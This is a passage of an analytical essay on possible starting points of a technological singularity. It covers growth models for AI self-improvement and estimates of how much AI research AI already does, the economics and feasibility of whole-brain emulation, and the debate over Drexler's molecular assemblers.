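growth rate of A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, which means the feedback parameter r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, as in the earlier equation, with b = λ − β. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

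For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and λ − β is 0.2. Each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, all the doublings together take 6/(1 − 0.8706), or about 46 months.

| Doublings completed | Software level | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling |
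|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 | 23.2 | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34.8 | 6.5 weeks |
| 15 | 32,768 | 40.6 | 23 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 43.5 | 11 days |
| no limit | no finite value | 46.4 | none |

The acceleration is easy to miss at first. The second doubling takes 5.2 months, about three and a half weeks less than the first, and a late product release could hide that difference.

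The outcome in the last row is unlikely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time one pass around the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, although companies may be able to improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

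### When people still do part of the work

Laboratories are handing research over to AI gradually, so the condition also has to cover the stage when people and AI share the work. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, weighted by importance. The simplest assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists often use to combine two inputs:

R = (AI effort)^f × (human effort)^(1−f)

If the number of people stays constant and AI effort rises with A, then R rises with A^f. The exponent in the growth equation becomes fλ − β, so growth accelerates when f is above β/λ, which equals 1/r. The critical share is 80% if r = 1.25 and 53% if r = 1.9. If r is below 1, no share is large enough.

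The critical share does well on the causal test. Below it, AI progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and computers, while above it progress would speed up by itself, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows once each fission causes more than one further fission.

But the crossing would not be noticeable on the day it happened. If λ stays at 1 and β at 0.8, and the last doubling took six months, the next would take about a day longer with f held at 79% and about a day less with f held at 81%. No existing measure of software progress is nearly precise enough to detect that difference.

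A visible speed-up would not show whether the critical share had been reached either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training hardware. A company still below the critical share can speed up its research by continuing to buy computers or by handing more tasks to AI. The direct test would be to stop adding people and computers and see whether progress still accelerated, but a company in a race has strong reasons not to try it.

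Human tasks could also be bottlenecks. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough AI effort can make up for any shortage of human effort, which may be false. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project can speed up at most tenfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as the company's model, Claude, writes more code.

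With bottlenecks of this kind, f no longer describes how strongly research responds to better AI. The response weakens as AI effort becomes plentiful, so an acceleration can start and then die away. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". In one of their examples, training a model requires two processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* excludes such spurts from its definition of an explosion by requiring the growth rate to keep rising as software improves. That definition is sensible, but it means that nobody could confirm an explosion at its start.

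If some human tasks were strict bottlenecks, progress would become self-sustaining only when AI took over the last of them. That handover might be easier to date than a critical share, because a particular person would have been doing the job, but it would come late. By the time people did only one day's work in every hundred, research could already be running up to a hundred times as fast as before, and people would already have noticed the change. Chan and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and others, who found that an explosion could in principle occur despite bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough in both software and hardware.

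Even if AI research crossed the critical share, the wider transition might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms but lack the data to surpass them at most other work, in which case software progress would accelerate without the economy doing the same. Chalmers's argument likewise needs a link between G and the abilities people care about, and he found this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

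### Estimates of r

Most of the evidence on r comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 study of three subfields of AI research, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. The study's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would put the critical share between 53% and 83%. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, for which there is no critical share.

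An older study by Ege Erdil and colleagues provides equally weak evidence in the same direction. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the study's median estimates of r were above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but not by a statistically significant margin. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from that study and from work by Daniel Eth and Davidson that, historically, better software has not made further improvement easy enough for progress to accelerate with a constant number of researchers. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI adding to the research effort.

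Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could become. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They start with training efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. If the calculation continues, it reaches infinity about two months later, which is a good reason to treat its results for the earlier months with caution too. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

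A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect some of the newcomers to duplicate work. The estimate is possibly this high because companies were adding computers at the same time as researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some gains attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power, and that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. But they also say r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a more capable AI might be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

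Computing power could itself be a bottleneck, because researchers need it for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra research labour can replace extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow as the largest models grow. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

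### How much of the research AI already does

The figures on AI's share of the work come almost entirely from companies that sell AI. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also rates how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. More broadly, OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says that almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas involves AI to some degree.

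Anthropic's 80% is a share of coding, while the 80% in the example above is a share of all the tasks in AI research. If coding made up 30% of the work, an AI that did 80% of the coding would be doing 24% of the research. The 26% figure is closer in meaning to f, although Anthropic did not design it to fit the Cobb-Douglas equation. That share rose by about five percentage points a month. At that pace, it would pass a critical share of 72%, which corresponds to r = 1.4, in a month when it went from perhaps 70% to 75%. That month would look much like the months before and after it.

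In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The milestone is easy to date because OpenAI defined it and decided when its system had met it, but reaching it does not show that the feedback has passed the critical level.

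AI systems do well on some tests of research skill but still fail parts of others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they had come close to the maximum score on the benchmark for this skill. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

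METR also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors had made the training 33 times as fast, and each 1% of speed-up took very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes AI agents' contributions so far as small. Since the models started after people had found the easier improvements, the result may reflect diminishing returns as much as the models' ability.

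Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check whether the feedback has passed the critical level. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- The first is the return to research, meaning how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The second is the percentage by which research productivity rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.
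- The third is how strongly software efficiency raises that score. They use a value of 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that this quantity has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product of the two quantities about 0.6, below the required 1, so they conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

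The gap between 9% and 15% depends on uncertain estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while an Anthropic document on one of its models gives a figure of about 4. The return to research is also uncertain. Besides the tripling they use, Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Ho in which efficiency rises tenfold a year once all kinds of software improvement count. Using that estimate in the same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the requirement from 15% to about 7%, which would put AI research already past the threshold. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and Cunningham and colleagues could reasonably reject mixing estimates in this way. Still, replacing one input with another published estimate is enough to change the answer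 from no to yes.

Chan and colleagues also say that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation, so their statement is not independent evidence. Clark signed their paper the month before he declared that the singularity had begun. The two claims are compatible because he uses "singularity" to mean roughly very fast progress, which does not require self-sustaining feedback.

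AI companies hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the laboratories spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, but not what the share was at the start. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on such spending, on the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, and on the pace of progress, partly so that somebody can detect the onset of an explosion. They leave a precise definition of the onset to future work. Better data would make it easier to estimate afterwards when a threshold was crossed. Recognising the crossing as it happened would be harder, because Cunningham and colleagues infer the return to research from periods of steady growth and do not expect the method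 to hold once self-improvement has made growth unsteady.

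## Would uploading a human mind be the event?

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that designs a better one, but uploading could start a transition without anybody designing a mind, because it copies one that already works. At ordinary speed, an upload would be no cleverer than the person it came from, so it would not be the superhuman intellect that Vinge described. But anyone with the file could copy it, so a laboratory with an upload of one excellent researcher could run ten thousand copies as soon as it had enough computers.

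"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call a model a simulation if it mimics only a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also mimics the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

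### What an upload requires

Uploading a mind would first require scanning a brain. Current methods destroy the brain, because they involve fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging every slice with an electron microscope. The experts at the Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.

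The second step is to turn the images into a model. Software has to follow each nerve cell from slice to slice, find its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other cells), identify its type and estimate how strongly it responds. Equations then describe how each part changes in response to its neighbours. Nobody needs to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the job to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in.

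Finally, a computer has to run the model, along with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings. The body and surroundings should need only a small fraction of the computing power. How much the brain needs depends on the level of detail at which finer differences stop mattering. An ordinary computer has such a level, since one can emulate its logic without tracking its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. They list eleven candidates, from large functional modules (level 1) down to quantum states (level 11). In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was between levels 4 and 6.

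| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second for one human brain | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Earliest year for $1 million, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nerve cells, their firing and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the electrical state of each part of a cell | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of many chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

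Sandberg and Bostrom made these projections in 2008 by extending past trends in computer prices. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so two experts within the consensus could still disagree by decades about when suitable computers would exist.

### Copyable workers

Hanson's essay describes a world where AI has turned out to be very hard, so human minds still do most of the valuable work. An upload that could do a job would then be worth a lot of money. His example is a contract lawyer. Suppose such lawyers earn $150,000 a year and an upload costs $20,000 a year to run. An investor can lend a new copy the price of its brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still consider its life worth living. More copies can do the same until the wage approaches the lowest that any one capable upload will accept. The lowest possible wage is subsistence,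 which for an upload is roughly the cost of running it. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones would be enough, and a large fraction of contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

Copying would also remove a limit on economic growth. Suppose output follows the Cobb-Douglas form and labour earns two-thirds of income. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the stock of machines and buildings raises output by only 26%, so each further round of investment brings in less. With copying, the labour supply can grow as fast as the economy builds hardware to run the copies, so investors can double both inputs and get twice the output. This alone would raise the growth rate, but the rate would keep rising only if the copies also did research that made the hardware cheaper or better.

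Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. People who owned shares, land or part of the loans could therefore become richer without working, but people with only their labour to sell would lose. He also expected uploads to have some difficulty taking over jobs at first, because workers learn most jobs by watching colleagues and few colleagues would be uploads. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies.

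Hanson developed the scenario much further in a 2016 book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. A critic at Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but complained that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". The wage argument is easier to defend than a detailed picture of upload society because it requires only a few capable uploads that are willing to copy themselves and free to compete for work. Governments might restrict them, however. Hanson foresaw calls to ban uploading or copying, but he thought a ban would only delay the transition unless there were a world government or strong agreements between countries.

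He also identified a threshold event as the day money would start to flow into creating uploads, since they would be productive workers. He called that day the "dawn" and expected a sharp transition to follow.

### The first upload and the first cheap one

The singularity might begin long after the first upload. Suppose the first upload costs $10 million a year to run and the cost halves every 18 months. To compete with a worker who costs $50,000 a year, an upload must become 200 times cheaper, which takes about 7.6 halvings, or 11.5 years. Until then, uploads would be well known but would have little effect on wages.

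The point at which uploads become cheaper than human workers is harder to date because workers' pay varies. If the cost of uploads kept falling at the same rate, they would undercut a professional who costs $200,000 after about 8.5 years and a worker who costs $20,000 after about 13.5. The first upload would have an exact date but few economic consequences. The large consequences would come from cheap uploads, which would reach one occupation after another over about five years.

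The two events coincide if the first upload comes late enough. Suppose computing costs fall on the same schedule, but researchers take another 15 years to learn how to scan and model a brain. Costs halve ten times during the delay, so the first upload costs just under $10,000 a year to run. It is cheaper than most workers in rich countries from its first day, and the $10 million that would have paid for one upload before the delay now pays for about a thousand.

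### Which technology comes last

Sandberg and Bostrom expected no single decisive breakthrough on the way to uploading, writing that the field "avoids any obvious technology thresholds and bottlenecks" because scanning, modelling and computing can all advance at the same time. But an upload needs all three, so whichever matures last determines when it arrives and how abruptly.

Hanson noticed part of this in 1994, when he argued that delaying uploads would make the transition more sudden because the supporting technologies would be more mature. Shulman and Sandberg developed a similar argument for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left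 to run copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware supply.

If software is the bottleneck, the first working program will have computing power to spare, as Vinge expected. This surplus, which Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang", would let researchers run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. The same reasoning applies to brain emulation if neuroscience is the bottleneck. He suggested speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience so that uploads would arrive while hardware was still scarce.

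Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later put rough numbers on the argument. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the level of detail required, the budget, the growth of computing power and the pace of research. Among scenarios in which uploads arrived, the median date was 2064. Computing was the last requirement met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Using an older set of data on computer prices changed these figures to 32%, 51% and 17%, which made a different kind of arrival more likely.

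The scenarios also differ in how much warning people get. If computing comes last, emulations of small animals will show that the method works well before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough might come after decades of apparent failure, when few people are still paying attention. If scanning comes last, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for very many copies.

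Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million would buy when emulation first became possible, since he thought an emulation at about that price could compete with a human worker. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, $1 million would buy at most one. In the other scenarios it could buy hundreds, and in the most extreme results, billions or more. He was unsure how seriously to take the extremes, and he warned that the model largely combined his own guesses. Still, the contrast between one copy and hundreds does not depend on the exact dates.

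### What emulations reproduce so far

As of September 2025, researchers were still struggling to reproduce the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but cannot yet follow chemical gradients, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, reproduces simple sensory responses and a realistic zigzag movement. One difficulty is that the connections do not fully determine the neurons' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside the synapses.

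Fruit fly researchers have gone further with a larger brain. They have complete, checked maps of the connections in adult brains, and models that use such a map have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. But all flies share these behaviours, so predicting them doesn't show that an emulation captures an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing this by training an insect or a snail, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation had kept the trained response. Current models would probably do poorly on that test, since most leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave.

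Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work through a microscope. One experiment recorded over 70,000 neurons about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly to track the fastest ones. A model called simZFish reproduces how the fish holds its position in moving water, and a robot using the model held its position by sight alone. But each unit in simZFish represents the average activity of a population of neurons, so the model is closer to a simulation than an emulation.

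Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten times that volume. Researchers have built models of mouse cortex, but they have to infer much of the wiring. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is less than a millionth of the organ, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

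The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

Computing is further along than scanning or modelling. Researchers have used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with very simplified neurons and no map of anyone's brain. If simplified neurons are enough, scanning or modelling will probably be the last to mature, and uploads could arrive abruptly. Modelling looks especially difficult because physical limits make it very hard to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Modellers would have to infer what each cell does from its structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that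 reliably. If a model must include the chemistry inside each cell, computing could still mature last.

### How would anyone know it was the person?

A laboratory would know exactly when it switched on its first upload, but it would still have to show that the program was an upload. It could not compare the program with the original person if it used current scanning methods, because they destroy the brain. Even if the person survived, the comparison would be inconclusive. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so a perfect copy would soon start to behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

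Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists several degrees of success. An emulation might behave like a human being in general, or resemble one particular brain more closely than any other. It might fill a social role, such as a job, or at the extreme, be indistinguishable from the original to people who knew that person. It might also have the same kind of conscious experience as the original, or be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom set the last few criteria aside because they consider them poorly understood and hard to apply.

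Language models have made the test with friends and relatives less convincing, because a model trained on someone's letters and messages might pass it without containing anything from the person's brain. A better test would ask about events that appear in no record but that a relative could confirm. Investigators could also check that the program came only from the scan, and compare its activity with recordings from before the person's death. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating even animal emulations, so people would probably argue for years about the first claim to have uploaded a person.

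Hanson's economics does not depend on settling that argument. A firm that wants contract lawyers needs to know only whether the copies write good contracts. An upload that had lost its childhood memories but kept its legal skills would push down wages as far as a perfect one. Employers could recognise a useful upload within weeks, even if the question of its identity were never settled.

Uploads do less well on the causal test, because Hanson's argument assumes that they arrive before human-level AI. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries off. That estimate now looks much too long, given how much of the work at AI companies is already done by their own systems. *Will whole brain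 emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post written with help from Claude Opus 4.6, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, AI would already have pushed the price of mental work below the cost of running an emulated brain, and the first upload would change wages very little.

AI might also complete the work needed to make uploads possible. It already does much of the neuron tracing for brain maps, and a more capable system might work out how to infer a cell's function from its structure. The first upload would then be a consequence of a transition that AI had already begun.

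## Would molecular nanotechnology be the event?

Unlike uploads and smarter machines, which would add new minds to the world, molecular nanotechnology would add a new way of making things. Machines too small to see would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Drexler introduced the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He expected it to bring as much change as "the industrial revolution, antibiotics, and nuclear weapons all rolled up in one".

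The candidate threshold event is the first assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including another assembler. Drexler called its arrival the "assembler breakthrough". People would need to build only the first one, since assemblers could make the rest.

### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler's argument starts with living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. Programmable molecular machines therefore already exist, and the dispute is about how far engineers can extend the principle. Drexler proposed to do so in three stages:

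1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and use cells to make them.
2. Some of these proteins serve as tools. Such a machine holds a large molecule, presses a small reactive molecule against one spot on it until a bond forms, and then repeats the operation elsewhere.
3. The protein machines build tougher machines from materials such as diamond, which can work in acid or a vacuum, where proteins would fail.

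The assemblers come in the third stage. They would build complex objects by adding a few atoms at a time, in almost any stable pattern.

Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and would fit in a box 100 nanometres wide. *Nanosystems* also describes a factory in which molecular arms work on parts as they pass on a conveyor belt. Freitas and Merkle note that thousands of these arms would fit in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across.

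Most products sold as nanotechnology are unrelated to molecular nanotechnology. The New Atlantis (2004) contrasts Drexler's vision with stain-free "nano-pants". Manufacturers make the coatings in bulk, without positioning individual molecules, and the coatings do not copy themselves. A letter reproduced in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) shows that Drexler had by then renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid the confusion. Rising sales of ordinary nanotechnology therefore do not indicate progress towards an assembler.

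### The arithmetic of copying

One assembler would be almost useless by itself. Even placing a million atoms per second, it would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Drexler's scheme depends on having enormous numbers of assemblers, which is why copying them matters so much.

Suppose a kilogram of molecular machinery can make another kilogram of the same machinery, and all of it keeps copying itself. After 40 doublings there would be about a billion tonnes.

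| Doublings | Mass | If a doubling takes a day | If it takes a month | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 tonne | 10 days | 10 months | 10 years |
| 20 | about 1,000 tonnes | 20 days | 1.7 years | 20 years |
| 30 | about 1 million tonnes | 30 days | 2.5 years | 30 years |
| 40 | about 1 billion tonnes | 40 days | 3.3 years | 40 years |

A billion tonnes in 40 days would overwhelm every existing institution, but 40 years is long enough for people to change course many times. Ordinary industry can also reproduce itself. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine shop or industrial park could build its own equivalent in somewhere between a few months and a year, whereas a nanotechnology-based replicator might take about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, a millionfold increase would take 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. (The book gives about 2.5 days, apparently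 because of a slip in the multiplication.)

Fast replication is not enough either, because it takes raw materials and energy. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes and would complete 40 doublings in just over 13 hours, but they run out of food long before that. Suppose molecular machinery takes 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram to make, somewhat less than aluminium. If it doubled every day, after about 33 days it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates, and on the fortieth day it would need more than sixty times as much.

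To keep growing, a population of assemblers would have to build its own power supply. If it used solar panels that took a year to return the energy spent on making them, it could double only about every eight months, however fast the assemblers worked. Thinner panels might return that energy sooner, but the date of the explosion would then depend on the panels as well as the assembler.

The table also starts late. Drexler's smallest assembler would weigh about 4 × 10^−19 kg if its atoms were carbon, so producing the first kilogram would take about 61 doublings. This would take about two months at one doubling a day, or 61 years at one a year. For most of that time, the product would be too small to see without a microscope.

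### Would nanotechnology be enough by itself?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom called superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important future technologies and thought that either would lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a human brain. Researchers could then use neural networks or genetic algorithms to produce a superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, or upload the minds of outstanding people and run them at high speed. Bostrom admitted that the software might be very hard to develop, in which case the singularity would have to wait for it or for uploading.

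He did not think nanotechnology alone would produce a singularity. Progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but people would still have to design the complex machines and medical instruments for assemblers to make, and he guessed that it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce one.

The design problem is easy to underestimate, because a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms and somebody has to decide where they go, or at least which patterns to repeat. Drexler proposed "design ahead", which means using computer models to design products before anyone has the tools to build them, so that plans would be ready when the assembler breakthrough came. This seems a good answer for simple products such as strong fibres, which repeat one pattern. It is less convincing for a device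 that repairs human cells, because its designers would have to learn from failures in real patients.

Other writers have treated molecular manufacturing as sufficient, but at least two of them were not predicting the effects of nanotechnology alone. In an editorial for a computer magazine, Mansfield (1987) warned that replicators could "supplant all human endeavor", but he also assumed artificial thinking far faster and deeper than the human mind. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected assemblers to build computers thousands of times faster than those of his day and to help minds emerge in machines.

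Without that help from AI, the forecasts are more modest. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares Drexler's proposal to a very fast 3D printer and says that, if his calculations are right, it could make physical goods other than food ten times faster and ten times more cheaply. A household that spent a fifth of its budget on such goods would save 18% of its spending if their price fell tenfold. Such a gain would be closer to Vinge's "glut of technical riches" than to a singularity.

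Events since 1998 have weakened half of Bostrom's argument. He saw nanotechnology as a way to get hardware for AI, but neural networks have advanced a long way on conventionally manufactured chips. The other half, that AI would lead to nanotechnology, still has defenders. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, names nanotechnology as a field that smarter-than-human AI would be likely to explore. If AI develops the assembler before humans do, the assembler will be a consequence of the transition.

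### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. Putting every atom in its place, he wrote, "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). He said that a manipulator would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms being moved would bond to them and would not come off.

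Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the assembler would not need to hold them individually. Cells show that this kind of chemistry works, so the reply answers the objection about fingers as Smalley first stated it.

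In the exchange that Baum introduces, Smalley then changed his objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that known enzymes need water and cannot make steel, titanium or a silicon crystal. An assembler that relied on them could therefore build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". If Drexler meant to do such chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know how.

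Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and other chemical groups fixed near the reaction site would do the work that water does around an enzyme. Holding the reactants in place would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He noted that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without water, by depositing them from a vapour. But that process coats a whole surface rather than placing atoms at chosen points, so the example only partly answers Smalley.

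In his last letter, Smalley compared chemistry to love, saying you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that a robot arm pressing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the intended one. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". This was his best point, because whether an assembler can build almost anything depends on how long that list is, and neither he nor Drexler could settle that by argument. The New Atlantis observed in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since *Nanosystems*. That may be so, but his design could still fail in the laboratory.

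A 2006 review by the US National Academies, *A Matter of Size*, took a position between the two men. It accepted that one could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but found no reliable way to predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies they would eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory.

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008). He thought that Drexler's gears and bearings came from large-scale engineering, where parts are rigid and stay where people put them. At the molecular scale, heat shakes everything, surfaces stick together, and surface atoms may rearrange themselves. The soft machines in cells use this shaking and stickiness, which a diamond machine would have to resist. Jones did not rule out nanotechnology, but he expected more from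 imitating biology and did not expect nanotechnology to bring about a singularity soon.

Drexler had discussed heat in 1986, noting that the machinery that copies DNA in some cells checks its own work and so makes less than one error in 100 billion operations. This shows that molecular machines can be reliable at ordinary temperatures. But these machines are soft and work in water, so the example supports Jones at least as much as Drexler.

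### A more gradual route

By 2003 Drexler was describing a route with many steps. Chemists would first use self-assembly, in which molecules join up without guidance, to make simple machines that work in liquid. These would give engineers limited control over further reactions, which they would use to build better machines. Drexler also no longer wanted swarms of tiny replicators. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix on the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-copying machines.
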